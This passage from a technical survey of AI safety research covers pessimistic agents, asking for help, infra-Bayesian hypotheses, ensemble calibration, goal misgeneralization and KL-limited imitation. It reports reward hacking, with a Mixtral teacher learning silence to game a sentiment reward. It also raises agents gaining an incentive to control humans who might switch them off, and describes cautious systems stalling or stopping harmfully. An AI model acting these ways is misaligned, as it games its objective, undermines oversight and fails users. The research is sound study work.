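The environments $\mu_E$ and $\mu$ make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so data observed before then cannot change their relative probability. As long as the posterior of $\mu_E$ is above $1-\beta$, the set must contain it, and any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then picks an action with a positive worst case or, if there is none, defers. This reasoning fails only if misleading observations make the true environment look very unlikely, and the chance that its posterior ever falls to a hundredth of its prior is at most 1%.

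The bound requires extreme pessimism. If $w(\mu_E)$ is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires $\beta=1-10^{-8}$. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which can make the posterior of the true environment quite large, but this doesn't change the ratio between $\mu_E$ and $\mu$. If the prior halves for every extra bit in a model's description, an event that takes 30 bits to describe gives a ratio of about one in a billion, and $1-\beta$ has to be about $10^{-11}$. The guarantee is therefore weakest for complicated catastrophes, which designers are also least likely to rule out by hand.

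The theorem also applies to harmless and beneficial events. A sufficiently pessimistic agent would leave the first cure for a disease to its mentor. If $E$ is the arrival of a new year, no action can prevent it, so the agent defers at midnight. When rewards then continue as usual, the agent can discard $\mu_E$. Without a positive minimum reward, such false alarms might never end, which is why the performance theorem requires one.

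Cohen and Hutter present the agent as an idealization. Computing the posterior is intractable except for very simple lists of models, and the performance theorem gives no rate of convergence. They note that traps make regret bounds impossible in environments this general.

### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the Bayesian posterior with a measure of how similar situations are. In the paper's model, the payoff at each step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it altogether. The total loss has to go to zero as the planned number of steps $T$ grows, whereas ordinary online learning only requires the average loss per step to do so.

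They first prove that this is impossible in general. If the agent asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps, then in the worst case it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. For example, suppose the possible situations fall into 10,000 equally likely sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000, and the mentor's answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Over a million steps, an agent that asks 1,000 times has to guess in at least 9,000 sections, so it makes about 450,000 mistakes. With an average risk of 1 in 40,000 per mistake, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000.

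This argument requires the mentor's policy to be arbitrarily complicated. The agent can succeed if the policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. It also needs "local generalization", which limits the harm from applying the mentor's advice for one situation $s'$ in another situation $s$:

$$\big|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\big|\le L\,\|s-s'\|.$$

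Here $\mu_t$ is the payoff function, not an environment. The algorithm is simple:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action based on some of the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent finds the most similar past situation in which it asked because the situation was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that action.
3. If the distance is more than $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor and does what the mentor does.
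4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks at random from time to time, to keep training the learning algorithm.

The learning algorithm limits the number of mistakes, and step 3 limits the extra risk of each one to $L\varepsilon$. By choosing $\varepsilon$ according to $T$, the agent can make both its total extra risk and its rate of asking go to zero.

The 2025 paper extends the method to MDPs with irreversible transitions and infinitely many states, where one mistake can reduce reward on every later step. If $n$ numbers describe each state, both the agent's total loss compared with the mentor and the number of questions grow roughly as

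$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}.$$

The loss compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and acts alone, so an agent that goes to Hell while the mentor goes to Heaven has a loss of $T-1$. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for infinite state spaces.

The guarantee is weak when states are complicated, because this growth is so close to linear. Ignoring constants, the agent still asks on 10% of steps after a million steps if $n=2$, and after $10^{22}$ steps if $n=10$. The algorithm also has to measure similarity perfectly, which the paper compares to having a perfect detector for out-of-distribution inputs. For instance, if cancer risk from a spot on an X-ray jumps at 3 mm, the measure has to treat spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm as very different.

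The agent learns only from the mentor's answers, not from rewards, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the agent to outperform the mentor. A 2019 result by Vanessa Kosoy does guarantee nearly optimal reward if the mentor always acts safely and sometimes takes the best action, but it assumes finitely many states and hypotheses.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that has no mentor and can only follow a baseline policy or do nothing. It follows the policy, and so learns from it, only when it can guarantee that a mistake would not be catastrophic. This approach is useful only where doing nothing is safe, which isn't always true for a car in traffic.

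### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

Both mentor-based approaches need some form of realizability. Cohen and Hutter's agent needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses, and the algorithms that ask for help need the mentor's policy to be in a known class. An agent in the physical world can't have an exact model of its environment, which is far more complex than the agent and contains it. If every hypothesis is wrong, Bayesian updating can still make the agent confident in one of them.

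Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing in 2020, allows a hypothesis to describe only part of the world. A household robot's hypothesis might give exact probabilities for how objects move but only a set of possible distributions for how people behave. Such a hypothesis is true if the world stays within the set, even if no single distribution in the set describes it throughout.

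Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, use a version for problems with finitely many outcomes. Its basic object is an affine measure, which consists of a probability distribution $\mu$ over histories, a scale $\lambda\ge0$ and an offset $b\ge0$. It gives a return function $f$ the value

$$a(f)=\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[f]+b.$$

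A belief is a set $\Psi$ of affine measures, and the agent maximizes the lower expectation $\inf_{a\in\Psi}a(f)$. If every element of $\Psi$ has $\lambda=1$ and $b=0$, this is the ordinary worst case over a set of distributions.

The agent can combine hypotheses by averaging them with prior weights or by taking the union of their sets. The union represents Knightian uncertainty, also called ambiguity, and its value is the value of its worst hypothesis.

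The scale and offset matter once the agent learns something. When it observes an event $L$, each affine measure keeps only the probability of histories consistent with $L$. The return it predicted on the other histories moves into the offset:

$$(\lambda\mu,\;b)\;\mapsto\;\big(\lambda\mu L,\;\;b+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[(1-L)f]\big).$$

Here $L$ is 1 on histories in which the event happened and 0 on the rest. The agent then rescales the set so that a return of 0 has value 0 and a return of 1 has value 1.

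This prevents the reversal in the urn example, where prior-by-prior updating made the planner change its bet. One third of the balls are red, and an unknown share $b$ is black. After the announcement "not yellow", the measure for each $b$ keeps weight $1/3$ on red and $b$ on black. Both bets would have won on yellow, so the offset is the probability of yellow, $2/3-b$. The table shows the two extreme cases.

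| Share of black | Weight on red | Weight on black | Offset | Value of "black or yellow" | Value of "red or yellow" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

"Black or yellow" still has a worst case of 2/3 and "red or yellow" still has one of 1/3, as before the announcement, so the planner keeps its bet. The set already satisfies the rescaling condition.

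### Regret bounds for partial hypotheses

Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, study how quickly an agent can learn with such hypotheses. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent chooses an action $a$ and sees an outcome, which determines a reward between 0 and 1. A model $M$ assigns every action a closed convex set of distributions over outcomes. Nature may pick any distribution in the set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far. If $f^M(a)$ is the worst-case expected reward of $a$ under $M$, the regret is

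$$\mathrm{REG}(M,T)=\max_{\text{nature obeys }M}\Big(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_t\Big]\Big).$$

Low regret means that the agent eventually earns at least what it could have guaranteed if it had known $M$ from the start. Several models can be true at once. If an action's average reward is 0.8, the models "the average is at least 0.5" and "the average is at least 0.7" are both true, and low regret on both means that the agent eventually averages about 0.7 or more.

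Their general bound is

$$\mathrm{REG}\le 2T\,\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon+\alpha+2T\delta,\qquad\varepsilon=\sqrt{\beta/T}.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the agent's total squared prediction error is at most $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ of the pessimistic agent), and the agent overestimates its total reward by at most $\alpha$. The coefficient $\mathrm{dec}_\varepsilon$ measures how much reward the agent must risk losing if the true model is one that its actions can barely distinguish from its current estimate. To keep $\alpha$ small, the estimation method works like a prediction market in which one bettor profits whenever the estimates are too optimistic.

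For robust MDPs with $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, they obtain a regret bound of about $\sqrt{H^2S^3AT}$, ignoring logarithms. This assumes that, under some kernel in the uncertainty set, the expected total reward from any point in the episode is at most 1. An earlier bound grew faster, as $T^{2/3}$, but on the same reward scale and ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller only after about $S^7A$ episodes, which is 30 million with 10 states and 3 actions. The algorithm is also not computationally efficient.

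Unlike most of the sample-complexity results covered earlier, this bound doesn't require training data from a nominal model at the center of the uncertainty set. The agent learns directly from an environment that may be adversarial. But every episode starts from the same state, so falling into a trap can ruin at most one episode. The bound therefore weakens the realizability assumption but doesn't address irreversible mistakes.

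### The trap bandit

Aryal and colleagues tested an infra-Bayesian agent on a slot machine with two arms. One arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a risky world, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000 on each pull. The Bayesian agents assigned a prior probability to the world being risky. The infra-Bayesian agent had the same prior over which arm paid more but treated safe and risky worlds as a Knightian union. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with the greedy Bayesian agents, which maximized expected reward without extra exploration.

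| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Prior for a risky world | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.99 | 0.04 | 9.6 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.65 | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | None | 0 | 39.6 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.4 |

In mostly risky worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent did as well as a Bayesian agent with the correct prior and far better than one with a badly wrong prior. Even the cautious agents had some catastrophes, because they had to try the arms to learn which one gave more reward and was therefore dangerous.

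The figures are consistent with runs of 100 pulls and a 1% chance of catastrophe on each pull of the dangerous arm. If so, the median infra-Bayesian run in mostly safe worlds chose the lower-reward arm on 99 of 100 pulls, losing 0.4 each time. In a risky world, each pull of the dangerous arm loses 9.6 on average, so that arm is worth pulling only if the probability of a risky world is below 4%. A Bayesian agent whose prior put that probability well above 4% would also have avoided the dangerous arm, so the large difference in the third row depends on how wrong the prior was.

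This is a small workshop study of problems without states. Its "trap" is a large loss after which the run continues, so the study doesn't test whether the agent can avoid a state it can't leave. The infra-Bayesian agent's hypotheses also always included the true world, whereas the main argument for infra-Bayesianism concerns agents whose hypotheses don't include it.

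## Does worst-case planning keep agents safe outside their training distribution?

An agent may meet situations that its training did not contain, such as a new building or a new kind of vehicle. The argument that worst-case planning will keep it safe there has five premises:

1. The new situation lies in the uncertainty set, or the penalty is at least as large as the agent's error there.
2. Any serious harm lowers the reward that the agent computes.
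3. At least one available action has an acceptable worst case.
4. Training finds the policy with the best worst case.
5. The trained network still follows that policy on unfamiliar inputs.

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and any serious harm reduces the return to 0, a policy that causes serious harm with probability $p$ has an expected return of at most $1-p$. A policy with a robust value of 0.95 therefore causes serious harm with probability at most 5% under every model in the set. If one of the premises fails, the agent can still be safe, but this argument is no longer a reason to expect it.

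### Uncertainty far from the data

Agents built from neural networks usually rely on ensemble disagreement for premise 1. Training forces the networks to agree only about recorded situations, which is why they disagreed far more about the unrecorded arm in the slot-machine example from Ni and colleagues. *UNIQ* (2026) describes the same general pattern, though its scale depends on the task, and Lin and colleagues say that errors outside the data typically correlate highly with such uncertainty estimates. Acting on disagreement can also help. In *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), planning for robustness inside a learned model did worse than the original policy unless the algorithm stopped each rollout where the networks disagreed.

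Disagreement therefore often ranks situations correctly, but a guarantee also requires the penalty to be at least as large as the error. Yu and coauthors acknowledge in *MOPO* (2020) that they have no estimator known to meet this requirement.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) tested whether disagreement within an ensemble of predictors ranks prediction errors correctly and, separately, whether it matches their size. The test used a released model of a four-legged robot. The model follows *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025), which uses the ensemble to limit the effect of model errors on the policy. At 100 predicted steps, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the error. But the error was within one standard deviation, as measured by the ensemble's spread, only 4.6% of the time, compared with 68% for a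 calibrated normal distribution. If the errors were normal and the spread were too small by the same factor everywhere, that factor would be about 17.

One reason the spread is too small is that the five predictors share part of their network, so they can disagree only about information that the shared part passes on. The released code also feeds all five the same average prediction at each step, so their disagreement doesn't build up as errors accumulate. When Singh let each predictor continue from its own predictions, coverage rose to 33%. A larger penalty weight could correct a spread that was too small by a constant factor, but here the factor changes with the number of steps. The recordings weren't chosen to be unfamiliar, so the spread can be far too small even without a deliberate shift. Singh tested one robot with one gait and trained no policy.

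Under a larger shift, the ranking can fail too. In *COMBO* (2021), ensemble variance failed to predict a learned model's error on two tasks that required generalization. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that narrow datasets made an ensemble of value networks overconfident outside the data. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026), separately trained networks learned nearly the same function, and their outputs stayed similar under a shift that increased their errors. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) reports a similar problem with uncertainty estimates for learned simulators, although it proposes a rival estimate.

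Larger models may make this worse. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) shows that disagreement between ensembles shrinks toward zero as each ensemble grows. For example, if individual predictions vary with a standard deviation of 1, averages of 100 independent predictions vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Disagreement between large networks could shrink in the same way if each one behaves like an average of many smaller ones.

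A single network's confidence is also a poor guide. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) analyzes classifiers built from ReLU units, a standard component that makes the network piecewise linear. Far enough out in almost any direction, the gap between two classes' scores grows in proportion to distance. If the gap grows by 1 per unit of distance, confidence is 73% at a distance of 1 and 99.995% at a distance of 10.

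When an ensemble of networks predicts the next state, the networks disagree more with distance from the training data, because linear predictions with different slopes move apart. But their error may grow faster than their disagreement. For example, if a robot's data all come from a flat floor, every network may predict more floor just past the edge of a stairwell.

A designer can instead write down the uncertainty set, but this leaves a similar gap. Cohen and Hutter object that standard robust planning assumes approximate knowledge of the transition probabilities everywhere, which requires someone to have observed every failure state the policy should avoid. Lu and colleagues' lower bound supports this objection by showing that an agent can't learn to recover from a state that training never reaches.

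The environment may also respond to the policy. Aryal and colleagues give the example of human drivers who anticipate how an autonomous vehicle drives. They might cut in front of a car known for its caution. The guarantee still holds if the uncertainty set includes such driving, but traffic data collected before the car was on the road won't include it.

### Harms that don't lower the reward

Suppose a delivery robot is rewarded for speed and not penalized for breaking a vase. One corridor always gives a return of 0.8 but runs past the vase. Another normally gives 0.9, but only 0.7 when it is crowded. A planner that trusts its nominal model takes the second corridor, while a worst-case planner takes the first and puts the vase at risk. Worst-case planning guards only against outcomes that lower the robot's return, and breaking the vase doesn't lower it.

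The best answer to this problem is to plan against uncertainty about the reward as well. Cohen and Hutter's agent also guards against harms that its designers never listed, but only with the extreme pessimism described in the previous section.

The worst case for the agent's reward can also differ from the worst case for people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) cites an argument that any behavior that nearly guarantees maximal long-term reward must involve extensive control over threats to the agent, including threats from humans. If the uncertainty set contains models in which people switch the agent off, worst-case planning could strengthen the agent's incentive to control such threats.

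### Goal misgeneralization

Even with a correct reward, an agent may learn to pursue something that only accompanied the reward in training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) call this goal misgeneralization when the agent remains capable in new situations but acts as if it had a different goal. They demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which in training was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall.

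When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still got past the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. Training on thousands of different levels did not prevent this, because the coin was in the same place in all of them. Placing it randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the results.

Success rates alone can hide the problem because an agent running to the right often hits the coin by accident. In *CoinRun* (2023), a replication, the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with a baseline agent's 55.50%. *CoinRun* plausibly attributes the difference to skill at avoiding hazards, since the trained agent ran straight past coins. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20% of each training level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

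The experiment bears on two of the premises. Langosco and colleagues used an actor-critic method, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates their value. The critic gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. Missing the coin therefore didn't lower the agent's predicted return, contrary to premise 2, even though the programmed reward was correct.

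Premise 5 would require the actor to follow the critic, but it didn't do that either. The critic's estimate was highest just before the end wall. When Langosco and colleagues made that wall permeable, the agent walked through it all 114 times it got there. So a cautious critic would not be enough to make the actor cautious in new situations. The experiment shows that an agent can remain competent in a new situation without keeping its goal. It can't show how often robust or pessimistic algorithms fail this way, because the researchers didn't test any.

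### Training against the largest regret

An adversary that controlled the levels could move the coin and expose the wrong goal. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) show in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* that an adversary that minimizes return may instead choose an impossible level, where an agent with the wrong goal scores as well as any other. They therefore study an adversary that maximizes regret, as Dennis and colleagues did.

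The main example is a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. In most training mazes the cheese is in the top-left corner, so going to the corner works as well as looking for cheese. A maze with the cheese elsewhere is usually "distinguishing", meaning that the two goals lead to different behavior.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, a share $\alpha$ of training mazes is distinguishing, and training stops within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, training may produce a policy that always goes to the corner. If a share $\beta$ of deployment mazes is distinguishing and going to the corner can lose more than $C$ in each, this policy can lose more than $\beta C$ on average. With $\beta=0.9$ and $C=0.5$, it can lose more than 0.45 on average, even if training stopped within 1% of the optimum.

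Minimax regret rules this out. The mouse sees the whole maze, so some policy is optimal in every maze, and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each maze and in any mixture of mazes.

They tested this in three maze games, varying the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10%. Domain randomization needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in two of the games, and about 1% in the third. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and some did so at lower shares. The best method edited existing levels to make new ones and calculated regret exactly, using a program that solved each maze. It was robust in all three games at every positive share tested.

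Exact regret is rarely available outside such games. In a game where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the same method did worse than domain randomization when it estimated regret from the highest return seen so far. High returns were hard to reach by chance in the distinguishing levels, so the method's estimates of the best possible return there were too low. The methods also couldn't help when training had no distinguishing levels and the edits couldn't create any.

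The theory also assumes that the reward is correct in the distinguishing levels and that training nearly reaches the minimum, which is a version of premise 4. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that this may become easier to satisfy because more capable systems should also make better adversaries. The Go experiments give less reason for confidence, since new adversaries kept beating programs that had already been through nine rounds of adversarial training.

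### When doing nothing is dangerous

Premise 3 is easy to defend for a factory arm, which can usually stop without harm, or for an agent that can defer to a mentor, like Cohen and Hutter's. But suppose a delivery robot is halfway across a road when a truck approaches. The table gives the robot's return for each action under three models of the truck.

| Action | Truck slows down | Truck keeps its speed | Truck speeds up |
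|---|---|---|---|
| Keep crossing | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Turn back | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Stop | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

If the uncertainty set contains only the first two models, the worst-case planner keeps crossing, and stopping is the worst action. Adding the third model gives every action a worst case of 0, so they all tie. Abate and colleagues' tie-breaking rule would still choose to keep crossing, which is never worse than the alternatives. But if stopping had a worst case of 0.001, there would be no tie, and the planner would stop.

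Penalties for uncertainty can cause a similar error. Suppose the robot's data contain thousands of stops on empty pavements and few crossings in traffic. A network that does not distinguish the two settings may assign a small penalty to stopping and a large one to crossing, so the robot stops in front of the truck.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a robot arm working near a vase. UNISafe, a method that treats unfamiliar states as unsafe, had the lowest failure rate when conditions changed. But it often left the task unfinished, because the networks in its ensemble disagreed so often that its safety controller kept taking over and the arm stalled. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. Stalling only wastes time in this task, but on a road it could cause an accident.

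Human supervision doesn't always provide a safe action either. Cohen and Hutter note that a mentor may fail to recognize a sequence of actions that leads to disaster, even if the mentor would never choose it. The robot in the road may also have no time to ask a mentor for help.

### Staying close to trusted behavior

A designer can keep the agent close to a base policy that people already trust, instead of estimating how dangerous an unfamiliar action is. Developers of language models do something similar with the KL penalty described in the section on learned rewards. This looks like strong protection because anything the base policy never does remains impossible, and making a one-in-a-million outcome certain requires a divergence of 13.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms).

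The base policy, however, only imitates the people whom the designer trusts. Let $\tau$ be their policy, $\beta$ the imitator and $\pi$ the agent. Imitation training makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ small, but safety requires a limit on $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$. Suppose the people never press a certain button and the imitator presses it 1% of the time. Then $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\beta)$ is only 0.01. If the agent always presses the button, its divergence is 4.6 from the imitator but infinite from the people.

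Cohen and colleagues prove that this problem is severe for an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every computable policy and halves the prior probability for each extra bit of program length. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the people's behavior. Alter it so that it switches to a policy with nearly maximal reward once some event $E$ happens for the first time.
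2. Both programs make the same predictions until $E$ happens, so earlier data can't tell them apart. If the change takes $\Delta$ extra bits, the altered program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability of the original.
3. Once $E$ happens, the agent can follow the high-reward policy for the rest of its life at a total divergence of about $\Delta$ bits.

At $\Delta=20$, the total is 13.9 nats, no matter how long the agent runs. More data about the people barely helps, because simple events that have never happened before keep occurring. Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses much the same construction to make a pessimistic agent avoid $E$, but here it lets an agent adopt a policy that the people would never follow.

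Cohen and colleagues looked for this effect in the language model Mixtral-8x7B. They trained an agent to play a teacher and rewarded it for positive sentiment in a student's replies. The untrained model played the student and served as the base policy. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and its empty replies were scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Switching to silence used much of the budget, but staying silent added almost no further divergence. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat agent 88.7% of the time and over the 10-nat agent 84.7% of the time. Longer conversations with the same total budget didn't bring the agent closer to normal behavior, so a low divergence per token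 gives little reassurance.

A silent teacher isn't a catastrophe, and the experiment doesn't confirm the part of the theory that says policies with nearly maximal reward are generally simple. It also used a single task and an older model, so it doesn't show how often current language-model agents would fail in this way.

Their proposed alternative is a pessimistic imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda introduced in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). It keeps a set $\mathcal{M}^\alpha$ of the most probable models of the people's behavior and gives each action $x$ the lowest probability that any of them assigns:

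$$\nu_\alpha(x)=\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^\alpha}\nu(x).$$

Suppose three models assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0 to pressing the button, and the rest to waiting. The imitator then presses with probability 0, waits with probability 0.7, and asks for help with the remaining probability of 0.3.

If the set contains the true model of the people, $\nu_\alpha$ never assigns an action a higher probability than they do. The agent's KL divergence from the people is then at most its divergence from the imitator, so a KL limit relative to the imitator also holds relative to the people. A smaller $\alpha$ makes the set larger and more likely to contain the true model. The sum over time of the cubed probability of asking for help is finite, so requests become rare, but perhaps slowly. Ignoring constants, the probability of asking could still be about 1% after a million steps.

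This approach requires a version of premise 1 about models of people instead of models of the environment. Cohen and colleagues don't know how to approximate the imitator in practice. They are reluctant to endorse using an ensemble where catastrophes are possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers all the relevant possibilities. Keeping the agent close to human behavior could also prevent it from finding good solutions that no person would try.

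### What a partial guarantee is worth

Defenders of worst-case methods can accept these objections and still argue that a partial guarantee with known conditions is better than none. Cohen and Hutter wrote in 2020 that they knew of no other general approach to avoiding failures that designers haven't anticipated. When the conditions are explicit, designers also know what to check. An engineer can measure the friction of warehouse floors and make a good case that the uncertainty set covers it, even without doing the same for every accident that could happen there.

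But the guarantee applies only if all five premises hold. If each has a 90% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the chance that all five hold is about 59%. The agent may still be safe in many of the other cases, so 59% is not an estimate of its safety.

Whether a partial guarantee is better than none also depends on how people respond to it. If caution halves serious accidents per hour but operators then run the agent three times as long, the expected number of serious accidents rises by half. Abdel Sadek and colleagues cite a related warning from Ngo and coauthors that making an agent's capabilities more robust without preventing goal misgeneralization could worsen outcomes, because the agent would pursue the wrong goal more competently.
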